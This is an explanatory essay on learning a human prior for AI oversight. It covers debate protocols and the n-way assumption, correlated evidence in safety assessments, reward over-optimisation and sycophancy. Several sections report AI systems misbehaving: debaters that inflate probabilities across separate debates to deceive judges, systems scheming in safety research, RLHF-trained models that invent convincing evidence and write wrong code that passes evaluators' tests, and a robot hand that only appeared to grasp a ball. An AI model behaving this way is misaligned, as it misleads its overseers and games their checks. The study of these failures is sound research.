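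*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that if such a reversal left Z containing a claim and its negation without probabilities attached, Prior(Z) would be zero. Either larger models would have to stop reversing meanings in this way, or Z would have to give the two claims probabilities that add up to 1. The number of sentences of a given length also limits how finely anyone can divide a path. However, a few hundred near-duplicates are enough to cause the problem, and any fluent writer can produce dozens without a special network.

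Irving concluded that knowing a fixed number of a claim's neighbours would not make it independent of all the other claims. His example does not quite establish this. In a random walk, today's position is related to every earlier position, but once yesterday's is known, the earlier ones give no further information about today's. If claims along a path behaved like this, a computer could find their joint probability from neighbouring pairs alone.

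Suppose 500 claims form a path, each claim has a probability of 0.9, and a true claim is followed by another true one 99.9% of the time. The claims at the two ends are almost independent, and the probability that both are true is 81%. The probability that all 500 are true is about 55%, but it would be about 86% if a true claim were followed by another true one 99.99% of the time. So even when judgements about pairs are enough in theory, people would have to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, which few could do reliably.

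Claims about the world also do not lie along a single line, where one known point separates everything on its left from everything on its right. On a plane, separating the inside from the outside takes a ring of points, and in a space with many dimensions it takes far more. Irving hoped that someone could choose a few extra claims that would isolate the dependence between the claims in question, but he had no method for choosing them.

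### The n-way assumption

Irving hoped that Prior(Z) could be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n claims. He called this the n-way assumption. If n were 2, for example, people would only have to judge claims in pairs. He did not say how the computation would work, and he apologised for being vague.

Even if people judged hypotheses rationally, they could not make all the judgements themselves. Among 1,000 claims there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so a network would have to learn to predict most of the answers.

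Taken literally, the assumption is false for n = 2. An example uses three claims about one roll of a fair four-sided die. Two of them are "it is 1 or 2" and "it is 1 or 3", and the table compares two choices for the remaining claim.

| | Third claim: "1 or 4" | Third claim: "2 or 3" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of each claim | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of each pair | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three | 1/4 | 0 |

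With "1 or 4", all three claims are true when the die shows 1, but with "2 or 3", no result makes all three true. Someone who knew the probability of each claim, and of each pair being true together, could not tell which case they were in.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a slightly different counterexample, with "it is 1" in place of "it is 1 or 4". The pairwise and triple probabilities are the same, but "it is 1" has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Asking about each claim separately would therefore distinguish the two cases, but it would not with "it is 1 or 4".

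Raising n does not help in general. The die is equivalent to two coin tosses, with the claims "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and either "the number of heads is even" or "the number of heads is odd". The example extends to ten tosses, with a claim for each toss that it is heads and one of the same two claims about the number of heads. Any ten of these eleven claims have a joint probability of 1/1,024, whether the last claim is "even" or "odd". All eleven have a joint probability of 1/1,024 if the last claim is "even" and zero if it is "odd".

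Texts about the world may rarely contain anything so contrived, but the raffle involves ordinary claims and causes almost as much trouble. The probability that any two tickets both lose is 98%, and it would be 98.01% if the claims were independent. No labeller could detect that difference, but the probability that every ticket loses is zero, whereas independence would make it 37%.

A dishonest debater could exploit this in the "2 or 3" case by truthfully telling the judge that every pair of claims has a probability of 1/4, then concluding that all three might well hold. To refute this, the opponent has to show the judge all the claims at once, which is easy for three claims but not feasible for ten thousand.

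### Splitting the text in halves

Shah doubted that this was a special problem. Christiano had always meant people to judge Z with the help of amplification or debate, and Shah thought an ordinary debate would be enough. In his sketch, debater A gives Z a probability of 10^−30, by multiplying 10^−13 for the first half by 10^−17 for the second half if the first is true. Debater B answers that Z has a probability of 10^−24, because the figure for the second half should be 10^−11. They disagree only about the second half, so they split that, and keep splitting the disputed part until it is a single sentence, which takes about ten splits if Z has 1,000 sentences. A then argues that this sentence, "a husky is a type of dog", has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in Z materially changes this.

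Irving replied that the debaters do nearly all the work and the person judges only one or two statements at the end. If those judgements are enough to settle Prior(Z), the protocol appears to rely on the 2-way assumption.

Shah then restated the problem. Splitting the text leads to the probability of one sentence given all the others, which a person can't see at a glance, so the debate has to continue. He considered this an ordinary debate in which either side may quote the rest of Z as a large reference work. If that was impossible, he asked, wouldn't ordinary debates on ordinary questions be impossible too?

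Irving thought that a prior for a long body of claims could not be built from judgements about a few. People may be able to check a debate about one question but not another, just as an algorithm may be able to judge some problems of a given difficulty but not others. Neither man knew what the transcripts would look like. Irving had thought about the problem for longer, and he took his failure to find a protocol as evidence that none may exist, or at least that finding one would take work.

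Their disagreement is about how the rest of Z affects the disputed sentence. If one passage says that huskies are a kind of cat, B can quote it and the judge will see why it matters. But suppose 1,000 passages each reduce the sentence's log probability by 0.01 nats. Together they reduce it by 10 nats, yet whichever passage B quotes, A can truthfully answer that it makes almost no difference. Shah's protocol works well when B can point to the passages that matter, but Irving was worried about effects spread across too many passages for B to do that.

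### Safety margins

Shah also asked what would happen if the n-way assumption were only approximately true. As AI systems become more capable, they can search more of the possible arguments, and eventually one of them should find an argument that exploits the difference. He saw three ways to avoid this:

- Show that no such deceptive argument exists, either because the assumption is true after all or because the protocol blocks arguments that misuse it.
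- Show that the arguments do no harm, for instance because a slightly wrong prior makes no practical difference.
- Increase n as the systems become more intelligent, so that they remain very unlikely to find a deceptive argument.

There is little room to increase n, because people can weigh only a few claims together, and that limit is what made the assumption attractive. Irving preferred a softened version of ruling out deceptive arguments, though he was not sure learning the prior would work at all. He denied that a clever enough system must find a way to exploit any assumption that is not exactly true. Computers round numbers, so their arithmetic is not exact. But in backward stable calculations, the computed answer is always the exact answer to a very slightly different problem, and no system, however intelligent, can find an input that breaks this guarantee. An approximate assumption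 may similarly need a safety margin that does not have to grow with the system's intelligence, and Shah agreed with this argument.

The argument shows that a margin is possible but doesn't establish that one exists for Prior(Z). The guarantee for arithmetic is a theorem with a known error bound, and nobody has proved anything comparable for the n-way assumption. The raffle suggests that no small margin would cover every case, because pairs that differ by 0.01 percentage points can belong to wholes that differ by 37. Irving accepted that researchers would first have to understand how the assumption fails. *Notes on Learning the Prior* proposes classifying the patterns of dependence that produce counterexamples. Developers could then try to build or train Z to avoid those patterns, or prove that any argument relying on them has a much simpler rebuttal.

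Irving doubted that people could settle every question about Z. Christiano hoped that amplification and debate could reproduce the whole structure of what a network had learned, but Irving suspected that this was impractical. He wanted a way to stop at questions nobody could resolve and admit uncertainty, hoping that people could resolve enough of the others.

In a later comment on the *Notes*, he said that some of a model's thinking is statistical, and that he did not see how people could interpret it without some simplifying assumption. That left two routes to safety. The first was that probabilities computed under an n-way assumption might capture enough that the available safety margins would cover whatever they missed. The second was that researchers might solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows, and then let the model act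 only on knowledge that people can interpret.

### Lying through normalisation

The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1. A debater can break this rule without being caught if each debate covers only some of the possibilities. Irving imagined a very long closed loop of statements, where each debate can examine only a short stretch. The debater gives a high probability to whichever stretch comes up. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, even though the probabilities add up to more than 1 across the whole loop.

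Suppose a pattern in the data has 1,000 rival explanations, exactly one of which is right, and each debate covers ten of them. In every debate, the debater claims a 30% chance that the right explanation is among the ten. Over 100 debates, with no explanation repeated, the claimed probabilities add up to 3,000%.

If the debater inflated every prior by the same factor, that factor would cancel in the search. But the debater can exaggerate the priors of whichever explanations are under discussion, then drop the exaggeration when those explanations appear as rivals to something else.

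When he began his notes, Irving suspected that the best version of learning the prior would be debate with cross-examination, in which one debater questions several copies of its opponent and no copy knows what the rest have answered. The loop made him doubt this, because to work, learning the prior would have to estimate the total probability around the loop, which a single debate never does. He suggested sampling stretches of the loop, checking whether the model consistently gave them too much probability, and training it to give them less.

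In the example, 20 random debates would easily expose the lie, since an average of 30% across 100 stretches implies a total of 30 instead of 1. Sampling is much weaker against a debater who rarely exaggerates. If only two of the 100 stretches were inflated, a random 20 would miss both about 64% of the time.

Irving's more practical example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Supply is elastic if producers respond strongly to a change in price. On Cowen's account, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it is inelastic. Irving did not vouch for the economics but wanted to know what would happen if people asked a model about the two policies separately. It could tell one person that stimulus is 80% likely to make sense and tell another the same about a higher minimum wage. These answers are inconsistent because together they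 imply that supply is probably elastic and also probably inelastic.

If both policies came up in the same debate, an opponent could return to the point where the two arguments diverged and ask whether supply is elastic. Either answer would contradict one of the recommendations. An opponent can't expose this conflict when the policies are debated separately.

Hubinger proposed letting a debater point out that the opponent would have contradicted itself on another question. To find out, the debater would question a copy of the opponent from before it saw the current question. He called this cross-examination of the zeroth debater. It would handle the elasticity example, because a debater arguing about stimulus could ask the copy about the minimum wage and show the judge both answers.

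As Hubinger recognised, the proposal fails when an inconsistency is spread across too many answers to show to a person. Suppose that in 100 separate debates, a model gives each of the 100 tickets in a raffle a 0.1% chance of winning. Its answers add up to 10% rather than 100%. Yet any 99 of them could be right if the remaining ticket had a 90.1% chance, so an opponent has to present all 100 to prove the contradiction. A computer could add up the answers for a raffle because the list of tickets is known and complete, but nobody has such a list for explanations of the world.

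Hubinger saw the same weakness in market making, a related scheme in which one model predicts what a person will come to believe and another shows the person information that might change their mind. The scheme assumes that any tree of arguments has a summary short enough for a person to read. He thought this was very similar in structure to an n-way assumption. He suggested adding links to the transcript so that a person could ask the model for help with a section they hadn't read. In theory, this lets the scheme handle a much larger class of problems, but he called the practical implications very unclear.

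### Combining correlated evidence

Irving returned to the problem in 2026 in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written with Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl and Jacob Pfau, his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next AI system is safe. The result would be an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment would draw on many pieces of research whose errors are likely to be related.

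In one example, an agent produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, a flaw in that theory undermines them all.

An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the next system has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper reports one test. A safe system passes every test. A scheming system passes each test half the time if the shared theory is right, and every time if the theory is wrong. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, a scheming system has a 60% chance of passing any given test. Assessors who treat the tests as independent will calculate that ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to 0.6%. That is badly overconfident, even if no paper contains a mistake, because the theory may be wrong and all ten tests worthless. The correct figure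 is 16.7%, about 28 times higher.

Besides shared theories, correlation can come from agents that share weights and training data, and from human reviewers who share biases. Papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, as with the claims about the die. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. For example, if a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

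Bowkis and his colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols do not deal with this satisfactorily. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so putting the steps back together is straightforward. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they are related. (Prover–estimator debate, in which one AI system assigns probabilities to the parts of another's argument, at least makes the uncertainty explicit.)

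The paper traces the difficulty to learning the prior and to Irving's notes. In both the search for Z and a safety assessment, people can judge the parts but not how the parts depend on one another, and an AI system under pressure to get a favourable result will tend to find the dependence that people overlook. Treating near-duplicate claims as independent makes Prior(Z) too low, but a safety assessment that treats related evidence as independent will be too confident. A safety assessment also has to give a calibrated probability, while the search only has to rank texts correctly.

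The safety assessment is the easier problem in one respect, because it relies on a finite set of papers, while a generative Z can produce endless variations on a claim. Engineers who write safety cases already draw networks that record which pieces of evidence depend on which, and the paper suggests such techniques may help. Assessors could also ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

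A more ambitious suggestion is to have an agent periodically condense the research into a few new studies, so that people have fewer results to combine. Developers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. Something similar might make Z smaller, but a short text that scores well can still leave out the rare claim on which a prediction depends.

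Bowkis and his colleagues also propose testing how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events. Developers could test the people who judge Z in a similar way, by asking them to judge pairs of claims already known to be true or false. They could then use the answers to compute the probability that every claim in a larger group is true, and compare it with how often this was the case. This would measure how badly a 2-way assumption fails on ordinary claims, but not what a system could find by searching for exceptions.

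## How does an error in the person's judgement reach the final prediction?

A mistake in a person's prior reaches the posterior at full size. For two hypotheses, A and B, Bayes's rule in logarithms is:

log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left-hand side is the posterior log odds, or A's lead over B after seeing the data. The right-hand side adds A's lead in the prior to the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better A predicts the data. Someone who overstates A's lead in the prior by d nats will overstate its lead in the posterior by the same amount, regardless of how many cases D contains.

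How much the error harms the prediction in practice does depend on the data. Suppose the person who misremembers the drawer as holding two two-headed coins instead of one tosses only heads.

| Heads in a row | Correct probability of a two-headed coin | Probability with the wrong prior | Error in log odds (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24.4% | 39.5% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 99.991% | 99.995% | 0.7 |

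The odds in every row are about twice what they should be. After five heads, this error adds 15 percentage points to the probability, but after twenty it adds only about 0.005 points, which would not change anyone's decision. This is what statisticians mean when they say that data wash out a prior.

The number of cases needed to offset an error in the prior depends on how well each case separates the hypotheses. If one text gives every correct label a probability of 95% and another gives it 94%, each case provides about 0.0106 nats of evidence, and about 650 cases offset a thousandfold error in the prior. If two texts give the same probability to every label in D, the cases do not reduce the error at all.

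### Where the data cannot help

The two accounts of huskies are in this position, because they fit the snowy photographs equally well and the account about the dog leads by 6.9 nats only because of the prior. The next table shows the probability of "husky" for a husky on grass when labellers underrate that account by various amounts, first for a Bayesian who weights both accounts by their posteriors and then for a search that keeps only the best-scoring one.

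| Error against the dog (nats) | Both texts, weighted | Best-scoring text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94.9% | 95% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 95% |
| 6 | 68.3% | 95% |
| 8 | 25.4% | 2% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 2% |

If the search keeps only one text, an error smaller than the dog text's lead of 6.9 nats doesn't change the predictions, but a larger error makes the prediction wrong for every husky on grass. Weighting both texts gives some warning, because the predictions become less confident as the error approaches 6.9 nats. The fit to D is the same in every row, so developers cannot tell from D which row they are in.

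Each labelled husky on grass favours the dog by 3.9 nats, so four of them would correct even a 20-nat error. Developers who distrust a prior should therefore look for cases on which the leading texts disagree. They won't find any for Christiano's hardest questions, because nobody can check the answers.

### Hypotheses ruled out in advance

As in the drawer of coins example, if a person gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero, no amount of data can raise its probability. More data will usually make them more confident in whichever false hypothesis fits best.

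The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to assign zero probability only to logical impossibilities, and called this Cromwell's rule. Even if the two-headed coin had a prior of one in a billion, thirty heads in a row would make it about as probable as a fair coin.

Setting a minimum is harder for texts because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^1200 strings of 300 words, so giving each an equal share of the prior makes its log prior about −2,760. In a task with 120 breeds, a text that identified every dog perfectly would beat random guessing by only about 960 nats over 200 photographs. D could make up for a prior that low only if it were much larger and distinguished the text from its rivals.

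If the search never proposes a hypothesis, perhaps because it is hard to put into words, the effect is the same as giving it a prior of zero, even though no one judged it implausible.

### Errors that grow with the data

A person judges the prior of a text once, but the score adds up a likelihood judgement for every case in D. Suppose labellers read one text a little generously and give each correct label 96% when the text supports only 95%. This bias is about 0.01 nats per case, which nobody would notice. Over a million cases it comes to about 10,000 nats, and the prior could offset it only by favouring a rival text by a factor of about 10^4343. In the husky example, this bias would cancel the dog's lead after about 690 photographs. As D grows, errors in the likelihood therefore matter more relative to errors in the prior.

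A bias that is the same for every text cancels when the search compares them, but a bias that favours some texts over others can change which one the search chooses. This could happen because labellers already know the right answers for D. A labeller who knows that a photograph shows a husky may overestimate how strongly a vague guide implies that answer, and is less likely to do so with a precise guide. The search would then tend to favour vague guides, which are little use on D*, where nobody knows the labels. Asking labellers for the probabilities of all the breeds before revealing the correct one should reduce this bias.

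Random errors add up more slowly. If labellers make independent errors of about 0.1 nats per case, the total over a million cases is typically about 100 nats. If one text truly fits better by 0.01 nats per case, it leads by 10,000 nats, far more than the noise. But when two texts fit equally well, 100 nats of noise will outweigh a prior lead of 6.9 nats. Over a million cases, the prior can decide between them only if the average error in comparing their fit stays below 0.000007 nats per case. That accuracy is more realistic for two texts that differ in a single sentence, where most errors should cancel, than for two unrelated guides.

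The same judgements produce the final predictions on D*, so a misreading can make those wrong too. The search can compensate for some misreadings. If labellers take "fluffy" to mean "white", texts that use the word in its usual sense will fit D badly and score lower than texts that fit D as these labellers read them. The search cannot compensate for a misreading that affects only the new cases, because such a misreading doesn't change the scores on D.

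### Searching for overrated texts

The examples so far compare two fixed texts. A search may score millions of texts and keep the highest-scoring one, and a text can score highly either because it is good or because people overrate it. Debate can have a similar selection effect, because debaters choose which arguments to show the judge.

Suppose a million texts are equally good, and the labellers' errors in judging their log priors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of the million errors is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 nats, a typical error is a factor of about 7, but the labellers overrate the text that scores highest by a factor of about 17,000. The largest error grows slowly with the number of texts, from about 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand to 6.1 for a billion.

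A cleverer search than picking from a list would make little difference. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when the true values of the possible answers to a question are independent and normal, no method of choosing an answer can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations over choosing blindly, where K is the KL divergence between the two ways of choosing. The same argument limits how far a search can select for independent normal errors. For the best of a million, K is about 12.8 nats, so the limit is about 5.1 standard deviations.

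When texts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for true scores and errors that are independent and normal. The real share is:

Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(error)]

If true scores have a standard deviation of 3 nats and errors have a standard deviation of 2, then on average 9/13, or 69%, of a text's apparent advantage is real. The best-scoring of a million texts will look nearly 18 nats better than average but be only about 12 nats better. Searching more texts still finds better ones, but their scores overstate how good they are.

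Rare, large errors are more damaging. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes labellers overrate it by a further 20 nats. A search over 100 texts will probably miss the phrase, and the text it picks will be about 6 nats better than average. A search over a million texts will find about 100 with the phrase and almost certainly pick one of them. Because that text is the best of only about 100, it will also be about 6 nats better than average, despite 10,000 times as much searching. If a search finds only one text with the phrase, it will usually pick that one, which is on average no better than a text chosen at random.

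### Random noise and systematic error

Whether a network inherits people's mistakes depends heavily on whether those mistakes are random or consistent. Networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for each correct one. With ten digits, the correct digit gets three of every 21 labels on average and each wrong digit gets two, so the correct one is still the most common. If labellers always mistake a certain style of 7 for a 1, far fewer labels are wrong, but the network learns to make the same mistake.

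Imitative generalisation is more sensitive to noise than digit recognition because it uses the probabilities themselves, while a digit classifier only has to rank the correct answer first. In the example, noise has reduced the odds of the correct digit against each rival to 3 to 2, or 0.4 nats, even though a careful person would be almost certain. Adding only 0.4 nats to a prior measured in nats would give the evidence far too little weight, much as using the wrong scale does when developers infer scores from comparisons.

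It can be hard to tell whether people's errors are random or consistently biased. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on language models. Some of that variation may be noise from people who have no real preference about routine answers, but the order of the questions and whatever the rater saw just before can also push answers in a consistent direction. The paper suggests repeating questions to find unreliable items and shuffling the order to measure its effect. Shuffling also reduces bias, because an effect that favours whichever text comes first averages out if each text comes first half the time.

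Shuffling does not help when everyone makes the same mistake for the same reason. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, people watched videos of a robotic hand and chose the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and more people watching from the same angle would have made the same choice.

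### Over-optimised rewards

Most measurements of these effects come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues measured how far this optimisation can go before it does harm. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised answers against these trained models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

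At first the gold model's scores rose along with the learned scores, but later they fell while the learned scores kept rising. For best-of-n, they followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice that. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had seen a similar rise and fall with human judges when they trained a model to summarise text.

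Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in the true score, because the score would keep rising under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

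This is another reason to collect fresh judgements during the search. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that in reinforcement learning, retraining the reward model in k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. By the same calculation, retraining does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from selecting for noise.

The experiment leaves out people's own errors, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because it defines the gold model's judgement as correct. New labels from a person with a systematic bias would contain that bias.

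Some training methods use people's choices to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fits them. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

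More judgements help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so this 500-fold increase would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most of their tests, and slightly better in a few, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. According to their theory, the search should be strong enough for the KL divergence to grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a weaker search wastes information and a stronger one risks over-optimising.

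They also tested random errors by flipping 33.6% of the labels, mostly in pairs where the two answers had similar scores. Growth was still slow, although the formula fitted less closely. Their theory explains that such noise is tolerable because, if each answer takes part in many comparisons, its share of wins settles near the right value even when many individual labels are wrong. But a bias towards one kind of answer would change that share.

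### A small bias under strong optimisation

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens to such a bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics covers any trait of an answer, so it also shows what would happen to a trait that makes people overrate texts.

In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A trait becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average exp(s × reward) than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues point out that when s is large, a few answers with extremely high rewards can therefore make a trait more common, even if answers with the trait get lower rewards on average.

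Suppose 10% of candidate texts contain irrelevant but vivid details, and labellers overrate these texts by 1 nat but otherwise judge texts correctly. Optimising with strength s multiplies the odds of a vivid text by e^s. With the same labeller bias, the share of vivid texts rises from 10% to 23% at a strength of 1 and to 94% at a strength of 5.

Optimisation cannot amplify a trait that no candidate has, and the effect is small when almost all or almost none of them have it. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreement. Developers can use this penalty only if they already know which trait people overrate.

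### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem with real people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained for this task and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

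Correctness hardly improved with training, but approval rose. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
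| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

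Selection alone can make the same reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose half the errors in a set of texts are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch half of the errors, and nine in ten of those that remain are subtle. If they check the surviving texts again, they will catch only 18% of the remaining errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts this for safety research by AI agents. It argues, without measuring the effect, that optimising for approval concentrates mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

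In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question-answering task saw the passage. The answering model saw only the opening, because the code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether its answers were correct.

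Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators face it too, although the paper does not mention this.

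The objection weakens the study as evidence about well-run RLHF. It matters less for the oracle assumption, because a labeller who judges a text on protein folding may, like a reward model that never saw the passage, be able to assess how convincing the text sounds but not whether it is true. The rerun shows that the same kind of training can improve accuracy when the judge has the evidence. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained a model on true correctness, and it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

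### From rewards to priors

The people or gold models in these experiments compared or judged answers but did not supply a prior. Their responses are closer to the likelihood in one respect. When the strength is 1, the reweighting in Shapira and colleagues' analysis is Bayes's rule, with the original language model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. An error in the reward therefore corresponds to an error in the likelihood, and the prior in RLHF comes from a network instead of a person.

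The inference to human priors rests on a shared mechanism. Whether people are asked "Which answer is better?" or "Which text is more plausible?", developers fit a network to their choices and then search for whatever the network scores highly. If people or the network overrate some texts, a strong enough search should find them.

The effect could be smaller here because a text also has to fit D, so an implausible text with an appealing style will lose if it predicts the labels badly. This protection disappears when texts fit equally well, as in the husky example. The effect could also be larger, because people have less to check when they judge plausibility. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a passage to read or a program to run, and trained models still misled them. Someone judging a general claim about the world may have only their own impression of it.

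Developers using RLHF can also stop early, when human evaluations begin to decline. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had access to it. To find the same point in a search over texts, developers would need to know how well each candidate predicts D*, whose labels they do not have. The old datasets that could supply seed questions would help here too. Developers could search progressively harder under a learned human prior and record when accuracy on the newer cases, which now have labels, stops rising.

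## How have other methods that learn from people relaxed the assumption of rationality?

Christiano expected researchers to relax his rationality assumption as they do in other methods that learn from people. Most of that work is about goals instead of beliefs, and mainly uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A car that pursues a driver's inferred goals, instead of copying the driver's actions, could avoid repeating the driver's mistakes and could cope with unfamiliar roads.

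### Choices as evidence of goals

An algorithm that infers people's goals from their actions needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists three common models. In the simplest, people always choose the best option. Under Boltzmann rationality, they choose better options more often than worse ones. Maximal causal entropy is a similar model in which people trade off reward against keeping their choices random.

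In the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. If options A and B are worth v(A) and v(B), the probability of choosing A is:

exp[β v(A)] / (exp[β v(A)] + exp[β v(B)])

The number β is the rationality parameter. Suppose A is worth one unit more than B. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, someone with a β of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. As β grows, the person approaches perfect rationality. (This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with values in place of scores.)

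Boltzmann rationality allows for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Suppose starting earlier would be worth one unit more to this student, but the student starts late on 20 papers in a row. A Boltzmann-rational student with those values and a β of 1 would do this about once in 250 billion times. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will therefore infer that the student prefers to start late, and each further late start will strengthen that inference.

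Rohin Shah said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that under the Boltzmann model, the right goal can explain a repeated mistake only if the person happened to choose badly by chance every time. He mostly agreed, though, that the model is reasonable when you don't know which biases people have, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one.

Researchers have also built biases into their models, such as short-sightedness or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Others model people's mistaken beliefs. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites work in which learning a person's mistaken beliefs about physics made the inferred goals more accurate. But choosing the wrong bias can be as bad as choosing none. If an algorithm attributes the student's lateness to a love of immediate rewards, it may infer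 that they enjoy long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues jokingly suggest that it might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

It would be better to learn people's biases from data along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both. They call a person's decision procedure a planner, meaning anything that takes in a goal and produces behaviour. A student who always starts late might:

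- enjoy working under pressure and plan perfectly
- want to finish early but underestimate how long papers take
- want nothing in particular and start late out of habit
- hate working under pressure and always choose whatever they like least.

All four accounts predict the same behaviour. Any goal can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. The husky error was easier to fix, since one photograph of a husky on grass would have largely corrected it.

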